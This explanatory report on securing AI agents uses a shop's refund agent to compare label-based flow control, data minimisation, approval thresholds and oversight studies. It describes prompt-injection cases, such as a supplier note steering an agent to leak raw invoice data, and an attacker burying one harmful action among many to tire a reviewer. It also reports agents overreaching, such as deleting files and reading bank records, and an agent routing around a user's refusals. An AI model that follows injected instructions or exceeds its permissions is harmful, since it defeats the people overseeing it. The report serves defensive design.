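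One remedy for label creep is to keep only the labels of inputs that affected the result. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. *Sightline* estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. It removed more label creep than any of the seven other methods compared, and when the harness enforced a trust rule, none of the 34 attack calls got through. But it kept the necessary labels for only "almost all" of the attack data. An estimate can drop a necessary label, so this approach is riskier for payment records than for a product catalogue.

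APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, keeps the strict rule but limits how far the labels spread. When the agent needs to read something untrusted, it can start a temporary copy of itself, called a branch. In one example, a support agent has to read a public list of reported faults. Before the branch opens the page, the main agent specifies that the branch may return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name, the last two each from its own fixed list. The branch's context becomes untrusted, but the harness passes back only those three values and discards the rest, so the main agent can still update internal databases.

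A hijacked branch could still choose the wrong severity level. APPA therefore keeps the returned values untrusted by default, and an organisation must decide in advance whether to trust them. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything it did, such as sending an email.

APPA checks labels before and after each call. The first check matters when a tool reads and sends data in one operation. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. The agent hasn't read anything secret when it makes the call, so checking only its current label would allow the call. APPA instead works out what the label would be after the ledger is read, and blocks the call if the recipient isn't cleared. The second check covers tools whose output doesn't match their descriptions.

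When APPA blocks a call, it shows the agent which permitted routes remain, such as using a branch or obtaining approval. On 20 simulated office jobs, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its attempts. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggested routes. No attacks succeeded in any of the three versions.

With the three models tested, APPA completed 87–91% of attempts at the office jobs, compared with 36–46% for two configurations of FIDES. Attacks succeeded against the FIDES configurations in 26–35% of attempts and never against APPA. This comparison favours APPA because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several kinds of rule that the jobs were designed to test. On another benchmark, no attacks succeeded against APPA either, but it completed fewer of the tasks involving an agent's memory than one of the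 FIDES configurations.

### Wrong and missing labels

All these systems depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, which is reasonable but leaves out anyone else who has legitimately seen it. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from.

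Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, reduce the work by labelling tools instead of individual pieces of data. Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies whatever the agent decides. The labels record whether a tool reads, writes or executes something, whether it acts on something local, external or physical, and how sensitive the operation is. They also record whether its results are personal and whether they are trustworthy. SEAgent maps which tools and agents have passed information to each other and checks for forbidden routes. For example, one rule blocks any route from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email.

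On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both of which needed at least three tools. In each case, the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled as unverified, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could exploit that trust. Allowing the combination of tools that the task needs would be safer.

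SEAgent also allows any action that doesn't match a rule, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. The rule about personal data applies only to email, so it wouldn't stop the refund agent from posting payment records in a chat channel. The shop should base its rule on who will receive the data, whichever tool sends it.

Ji and colleagues had a model suggest the labels and people correct them. Yan's tests on tool labelling showed that this human check is necessary. Even so, a company with hundreds of tools may need months to label everything. APPA lets it start sooner by marking unlabelled data as "unknown". The agent can work with this data until it calls a tool for which the label matters, such as one that sends email. The harness then blocks the call unless an approved check can supply the missing label. The company limits in advance how permissive that label can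 be. It can therefore begin with its most sensitive destinations.

### Who may lower a label

Someone has to be able to relax a label, or the shop could never publish even a sales total. The agent's own model shouldn't have this power, because an injected instruction could cause the model to use it.

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, which is built on FIDES, lets the user vouch for untrusted data. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without the user vouching for it, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each action. If the user first reads the email and confirms that it is safe, the agent can treat it as trusted and do all ten. Prudentia also gives the model the labels and policies, so that it can avoid plans the harness would block.

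In a test on AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES 75.7%. The researchers assumed that the user would approve whatever was necessary, so the test doesn't show whether real users would notice an instruction hidden in an email. Vouching for a long email is risky because one mistake affects every action that follows.

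Prudentia doesn't let users lower secrecy labels in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether someone should share private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should approve each message. This seems right, since a manager might want an accountant to see a payment record today without making it available to everyone the agent contacts.

Similarly, an approval in APPA covers one exact call, including its recipient and content. It doesn't change the data's label, so the next attempt to send the same data needs a new approval. The organisation decides in advance what each approver may allow. It can also register a program that removes sensitive details and gives the cleaned result a more permissive label. A program is better than repeated approvals when the same kind of release happens every week, because someone can examine the program carefully once.

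### Giving the agent less data

An agent can't leak data it never receives, and that data needs no label. AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues, gives each task to a temporary agent that starts with no personal information. A data minimiser checks each request for information against the task and releases only what the task needs. If a release would create a privacy risk without enough benefit, the minimiser withholds the data and may have the agent ask the user for a justification. Another filter checks the temporary agent's results before they return to the agent that holds the user's profile.

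The minimiser adjusts its policy based on how well earlier tasks went, so the user doesn't have to write detailed rules, but it could learn to release too much. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a firewall with fixed rules, which checks every message to and from outside services. A job like the shop's needs the same fields each week, so a person can choose them by hand.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) provides a quick way to spot agents that have too much access. It lists three properties:

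- The agent processes untrusted input.
- The agent can access private data or sensitive systems.
- The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in any one session. If it needs all three, a person should supervise it. The refund agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, opens payment records and sends out money and messages.

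The shop could have one agent read the emails and another handle the payments, but this helps only if the first agent returns something much narrower than the customer's text, such as an order number. If it passes on the text itself, the second agent also has untrusted input, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' example with the job applicants. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. One that reads strangers' emails and posts to a public page could be tricked into posting abuse, even though it has no private data to leak.

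### Connector groups and sensitivity labels

Some business products offer simpler controls. In Microsoft's Power Platform, which companies use to build apps and automated processes, an administrator can sort connectors (links to services such as email or a database) into business, non-business and blocked groups. An app can't combine a business connector with a non-business one, and nobody can use a blocked one.

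These groups are easy to understand, but they apply to services, not to the data itself. If the shop puts its payment system and its chat service in the business group, the agent can still copy bank details into the shared channel. If it puts them in different groups, an app that reads the payments can't post even a harmless total to the channel. The shop would have to calculate the total in one app and post it from another.

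Microsoft also offers sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", which stay with a document or email. When Copilot creates a document from labelled files, the new document can inherit the label with the highest priority, which is a version of the strictest-label rule. An administrator can also stop Copilot from using content with a particular label. Labels are more precise than grouping connectors, but rules based on them don't protect unlabelled files.

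A small business may get most of the benefit from these built-in controls, because systems such as CaMeL and FIDES require programmers to adapt the harness and write policies. The groups and labels are particularly useful for keeping an agent away from the most sensitive data altogether.

### Data limits in the refund plan

The shop can limit each class of data in the refund plan as follows:

| Data | Where it may go |
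|---|---|
| Text of a customer's email | A quarantined model, and drafts that staff will finish |
| Order details | The refund agent, and the reply to that customer |
| Full payment record | The payment company and the finance staff |
| Refund status and refundable amount | The refund agent, and the reply to that customer |
| Weekly totals | The shared channel |

In step 1, the quarantined model reads each email and returns an order number and one of a few reasons, such as "arrived damaged" or "never arrived". If a claim fits none of these reasons, the harness leaves it for the staff. The agent that can pay refunds never sees the customer's text, so instructions in a fraudulent email can't reach it, but a customer can still lie about a damaged parcel.

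The agent doesn't need the full payment record in step 3 either. A narrower lookup can return whether the shop has already refunded the order and how much remains to refund, without any card or bank details. This lowers the risk rating for step 3 from medium to low. It also keeps those details from the company that provides the AI model. The shop should count that company as another destination because it receives everything the model reads.

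In step 7, a short program now writes the weekly summary instead of the agent. It counts the refunds and posts four numbers: refunds paid, total amount, claims refused and claims left for staff. The posting tool accepts only these numbers, so neither the agent nor a customer's email can add text.

The total comes from payment records, so under the strictest-label rule only the finance staff could read it. The finance manager therefore has to authorize the program to lower the label for these four numbers and nothing else. The manager should also consider weeks with only one refund, when the total reveals exactly what that customer received and a contractor who knows about the order might work out who it was. The program can leave out the amount whenever there are fewer than, say, five refunds.

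Outsiders will still see the summary, but the shop knows in advance what it can contain and can correct a wrong number the next day. This lowers the rating for step 7 from high to medium, so the refund payment in step 4 is now the only high-risk step.

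## Deciding which steps need a person's approval

The agent makes the refund payment in step 4 about 200 times a week. Someone who has to approve every payment will spend most of their time on small refunds, but without any approval an expensive mistake could go through. The shop therefore needs a way to choose which payments need a person's approval.

### Plans, single steps and standing rules

A person can approve the whole plan, approve single steps as they come up, or set a rule in advance for all actions of one kind.

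| What the person approves | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | The order of the steps and where data goes | Details the agent hasn't read yet, such as the amount |
| A single step | The exact tool and inputs | How the step fits with earlier ones |
| A standing rule | A whole kind of action, without time pressure | The facts of each case |

Approving a plan takes only one decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that it may be better for reviewers to edit a plan than simply accept or reject it. A manager could then have removed the email deletion and approved the rest. A second approval step can cover details the plan leaves open. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products,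 the programming agent Devin asks a person to approve its plan and, later, the finished code.

A reviewer who approves a single step can see its real inputs, but these can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation, which helps if it is correct.

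A reviewer can also understand a step fully and still miss the problem it creates in combination with earlier steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent ends up sending an attachment built from the raw invoice data, even though each step passes its own check. The paper proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the steps so far, alongside the user's original restriction.

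Standing rules can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the "never" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and sending everything else to a person. If the "allow" rules were checked first, a rule allowing small refunds could override one that forbids refunding the same purchase twice. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for most of their rules.

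With an "always allow" button, like the one in MiniScope, a user turns one approval into a standing rule, often without much thought. The survey of agent products found that this was the most common design. *Trident* (2026), a proposed security system for agents, offers a more cautious version. The user can approve one exact call or ask for a rule that allows, for example, further payments to the same supplier. A model drafts the rule, a program checks it against a fixed policy, and the user confirms it. The rule can limit the number of uses, and it expires when the task ends.

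The shop can combine all three. The finance manager approves the plan once, then again whenever it changes. A standing rule allows small refunds, and a person approves each large refund.

### When a review is worth its cost

To decide what counts as large, the shop can estimate four quantities:

- p, the chance that the step is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong
- d, the chance that a reviewer catches the error
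- c, the cost of the review

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review is therefore worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a review costs $2, or four minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. If the shop never recovers a wrong refund, L is the amount of the refund. The threshold is then

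L = c / (p × d) = $2 / (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ $167

The table applies this to a week's refunds, with invented averages for each group.

| Size of refund | Number per week | Average | Expected saving per review | Ask a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 160 | $30 | $0.36 | No |
| $50 to $150 | 30 | $100 | $1.20 | No |
| Above $170 | 10 | $250 | $3.00 | Yes |

The number of requests falls from 200 to 10. The shop still loses an average of $156 a week on wrong refunds among the other 190, but reviewing them would cost $380 and prevent only about $94 of that loss.

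*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking figures that software has read from financial documents. Instead of d, it uses r, the chance that an item is still wrong after review, and recommends a review when (p − r) × L > c. In the shop's case, r is 0.8%, which gives the same threshold. This version more easily accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If r is as high as p, a review isn't worthwhile however large the loss.

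The shop can estimate p by running the agent on old claims and checking the results. If someone checks n independent claims and finds no errors, p may still be above zero, and its upper 95% confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 149 claims without an error to bring this limit below 2%, and more if errors come in clusters, for instance because the agent misunderstands one product's return policy.

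Estimating d is harder, partly because d depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1% of refunds are for the wrong item and another 1% are for false claims. A reviewer who can see the order might catch 95% of the first kind but only 25% of the second, an average of 60%. A photo of the damaged parcel would help the reviewer catch more false claims. If it raised the average to 80%, the threshold would fall to $125.

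The riskiest item is therefore not always the one most worth reviewing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value* with 720 answers to finance and science questions. Half the answers were wrong, and only a fifth could be reviewed. One method ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong, while another also considered how serious an error would be and how easily it could be corrected. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, but after corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the first method and 72% under the second. No people took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable, so the size of the improvement may differ in practice.

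### When more requests lower the catch rate

The calculation so far assumes that d stays the same however many requests the reviewer gets, but reviewers probably become less careful as they review more. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for example, found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments.

Suppose the catch rate d falls to 0.2 when the shop sends all 200 refunds for approval. The threshold then rises to $500, and even the $250 refunds are no longer worth reviewing. The shop would spend $400 a week to prevent about $41 in losses. Reviewing only the ten large refunds at the original catch rate would cost $20 a week and prevent $30 in losses. If d fell below about 0.15, reviewing all 200 would prevent less than reviewing those ten, so it would be the worse choice even if the reviewer's time were free.

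Besides taking time, an extra request can therefore make the reviewer worse at all the others. Suppose the shop adds the 30 medium-sized refunds and d falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Reviewing them costs $60 and prevents $30 in losses, but the reviewer also prevents $5 less in losses from the ten large refunds.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by a programming agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeded its capacity. Each further request then made it 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy asked about 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

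An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system sent most of the harmless actions to the reviewer for approval, 50 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26% of them, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this particular way. Many of the actions were also deliberately hard to judge. The shop can't use the results to work out how many requests its own staff can handle, but they are a good reason to limit how many each person receives. The paper on financial documents includes such a limit and adds that, if no threshold meets both the limit and the maximum acceptable error rates, the system isn't ready to run unsupervised. The shop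 should then narrow the agent's tools further or train more reviewers, rather than just raise the threshold until the queue is short enough.

### Losses the rule misjudges

The rule applies to each refund separately, so it can miss many small losses with the same cause. A fraudster who sends 50 false claims for $45 each could take $2,250 without triggering a request for approval. Anyone who learns the threshold can also keep each claim just below it.

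The harness should therefore add up the refunds for each customer, delivery address and payment card, and apply the threshold to the total. It should also pause if the shop's weekly total is unusually high, since a fault in the agent could affect unrelated customers. With the invented figures above, an ordinary week comes to $10,300, so the shop might set the weekly limit at $12,000.

Some harms have no obvious price, such as when an agent accuses an honest customer of fraud or reveals someone's illness. Inventing a dollar figure for them would make the shop's calculation look more precise than it is. The paper on financial documents recommends monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and severity classes otherwise. For a small number of serious harms, the shop can decide that the agent must always ask for approval or must never act.

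The rule also doesn't determine whether a step is safe enough after the review. For a $10,000 refund, a review reduces the expected loss by $120 but leaves $80. A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the remaining errors would reduce the expected loss to $32, though in practice the second reviewer may rely on the first and catch fewer errors. If the remaining expected loss is still too high, a member of staff should handle the refund without the agent.

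### Tiers in published guidance

Many organisations will want something simpler than a calculation for every kind of action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, and medium-risk actions while an operator is kept informed. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval.

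AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It lets the agent read data freely but requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes, and more demanding approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The two pages differ on the shop's template emails, which are medium-risk but go to customers. The first page's approach seems more sensible here, because the agent can't choose the recipient or write its own text. Read literally, both pages would require a person to approve all 200 refunds, although AWS warns that reviewing every action leads people to approve without thinking.

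AWS also advises against letting a model choose the tier if that model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could use the text to make it classify a dangerous action as harmless. A fixed dollar threshold avoids this problem.

Singapore's framework is now at version 1.5, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated in June. It recommends approval for four kinds of action:

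- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount

The framework gives payments as an example of irreversible actions, but it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop's threshold is consistent with it. The category for unusual behaviour could cover cases below the threshold, such as a customer's third claim in a month.

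In one of IMDA's case studies, a company called Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. This last tier is a useful addition to AWS's three tiers, because approval may not be enough for the most dangerous actions. The case study includes Dayos's savings but no error rates.

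### Permission and ability

An agent may still need approval for some steps even as models improve and it makes fewer mistakes. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) propose rating what an agent can do separately from what it may do. They compare the agent to a person in an organisation who can do a task alone but still has to get approval first.

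Their scale for ability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The scale for permitted autonomy runs as follows:

- **A1:** The agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- **A2:** The agent gives advice and people carry it out.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, must be reversible, or must have other safeguards.
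- **A4:** People set the goal and limits but don't approve individual actions.
- **A5:** People set general policies and the agent makes the decisions.

The agent's ability sets the highest level it could have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the organisation moves down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the organisation has to redesign the system.

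ExxonMobil has deployed two systems one level below their ability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4 but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells and only gives advice, because a wrong decision about equipment may be impossible to reverse once the equipment is in the ground. These examples show that the method is usable, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare its results with those of any other method.

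| Guidance | What decides | Refunds above $167 | Smaller refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Type of action, risk and reversibility | Approval | Approval |
| IMDA | Stakes, reversibility, unusual behaviour and the user's own limits | Approval | May go ahead below a set amount |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ability sets the ceiling, then risk and accountability | A3 | A4, or A3 if the limits on refunds count as a safeguard |

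A single autonomy level is too coarse for the refund agent because the shop wants to treat large and small payments differently. The separation is most useful when the shop changes models. A better model might reduce p, and the shop can then recalculate the threshold, but it shouldn't give the agent more freedom until someone decides to.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

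- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it. This doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For an agent that makes irreversible payments, though, an approval checkpoint may be the most practical way to let people override a decision, because stopping the agent after a payment doesn't recover the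 money.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They now take effect on two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
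- **2 August 2028** for systems covered by EU product safety law under Annex I, such as certain medical devices.

A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

An organisation can't avoid these rules by adding an approver. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because handling refunds isn't one of the listed areas, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would be.

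### Who approves, and what happens when nobody answers

The office manager who asked an agent to pay Halden Press could also approve the payment. Self-approval is convenient, and the manager knows which invoice was meant, but it offers no protection if the manager is dishonest or has misunderstood the invoice. AWS supports a simple confirmation when the user is also the approver and a separate workflow when somebody else reviews the request.

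The shop should have someone in finance approve large refunds, and that person should not have started the weekly run or dealt with the claim. Otherwise, an employee could submit a false claim for their own order and approve it. In a very small business, the approver may have to be the owner.

The agent shouldn't control whether it has to ask for approval. To enforce legal limits on agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a separate system that decides when to consult a person. The agent can't create, suppress or bypass these requests. The system records the name of the person who gives each approval. If too many requests arrive, it either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. The paper acknowledges that the system can't guarantee the quality of anyone's judgement.

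People may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their ratings of the 125 actions agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Real people might agree more or less. Either way, the shop should write down what the approver has to check, such as whether the items match the claim and whether the customer has made similar claims before.

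AWS recommends that each approval request include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what has happened so far. IMDA prefers short requests and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The shop could put the order, the amount and any earlier refunds at the top, taken from its records, and put the agent's explanation below for anyone who wants more detail.

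The harness should never treat an unanswered request as approved. AWS recommends setting a deadline, then passing the request to a second reviewer and finally falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when supervisors can't be reached. For the refund agent, the request could go to a deputy after one working day. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the refund stays unpaid and the harness sends the customer a template message explaining that the shop is still checking the claim.

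Blocking a step until a person approves it isn't always the safest choice. If an agent wants to freeze a customer's account because somebody appears to have stolen the password, waiting until Monday for approval could make things worse. A freeze is easy to reverse, so the shop could allow it with a standing rule and have a person review it afterwards.

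## What people do when an agent asks for approval

The refund agent calculation used an invented figure of 60% for the share of wrong refunds a reviewer catches. Results from studies of real people vary widely. In one experiment, people who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. In another, paid testers stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

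Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), its main finding is that commercial products often make users choose between approving many actions by hand and letting a model decide, with little transparency or control. Users can also set rules in advance, but Michael and Roesner found that these rules may not fit later situations.

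### One simulated day, supervised in three ways

In August 2026, Yan compared these three options in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

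One group decided whether to allow or refuse each action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight go ahead and referring ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and always went ahead.

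| How permission worked | People | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the 20-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

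The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, while 16 were "never" rules and ten were "allow" rules. The "ask" rules made the agent ask the user about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and users approved 133 of them. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. Users therefore personally approved 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything the tasks required. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". The people could not have known what the assistant would try later, so leaving the decision until then may have seemed reasonable.

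This group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, while the people who reviewed every action approved only 40%. The reason for this difference is less clear. It may be partly that the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer requests, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the group also blocked less overreach in total. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so participants couldn't have judged how well they were protected by how they felt.

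Under automated review, the model flagged every overreach action, and users then approved 46% of them. If the harness had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

An approval in this study wasn't always a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which they hadn't requested but may well have wanted. But participants' preferences were not very stable. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group was asked to approve an overreach action they had earlier said "never" to, and in 24 of these they approved it.

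The study has other limits. No real money or messages were at stake, and the average session took about 11 minutes. Yan worked alone and later added participants to the standing-rules group without randomly assigning them. The result was similar among the 94 people originally assigned at random, but only 16 of them had standing rules. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of letting users write the rules.

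### Developers who can read the commands

Even among software developers, who can read most of the commands an agent wants to run, many often approve some types of action with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

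Reviewing the finished code doesn't make up for failing to review the agent's actions closely, because an action can do harm without leaving a trace in the code. For example, an agent might read a password file and send its contents elsewhere. About a fifth of the developers often let agents read such files without close review, and more than a third often let them access the internet or connected tools without it.

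Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

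Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were more careful with several kinds of dangerous action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but they can't tell whether inspecting diffs makes developers more careful or careful developers inspect more diffs.

These answers are all self-reported. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can also be sensible. The researchers had to discard almost two-thirds of the submissions, many of which were duplicates or completed suspiciously fast.

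Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they make approval decisions and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

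People check some requests more closely than others. About three-quarters looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. In addition, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the system's administrator. An organisation could turn limits like these into "never" rules, so that they still apply when someone is in a hurry.

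Refusing a request can also have an unclear result. One interviewee refused several requests from the programming agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. A user could then forbid anything that requires a password, not just opening one password file.

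Even a careful reader may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes requests that showed a command but not its effects. In one example from Codex, the command is a long line of code that checks for a file, changes a word in it and searches for the result. The request also includes an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can edit almost any file the user can edit. Someone who chooses this option to save time on one small change also lets the agent use "sed -i" on other files without asking.

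User review was a factor in 105 of that paper's 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. We can't tell from these reports how often approval fails, because people rarely write about refusing a dangerous command.

### What usage records and a planted command show

Records of people's behavior avoid the problems of self-reporting. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

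A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to disagree with it, though they may have done so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar period, the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This can work well for code, but not for irreversible steps such as refunds.

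Anthropic tested approval directly with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Approving the command had no real effect.

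The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same throughout.

The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a person check everything the reviewer allowed would therefore have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

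The study is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands mixed in with many routine ones. If the shop's reviewer were equally inattentive, the threshold for reviewing a refund would rise from $167 to about $735. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and the study comes from the company that sells the automated reviewer.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, stopping about 60% of overreach when they approved every action. They saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and their whole job was to supervise the assistant, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding tasks. The two experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that working conditions greatly affect how well people review requests.

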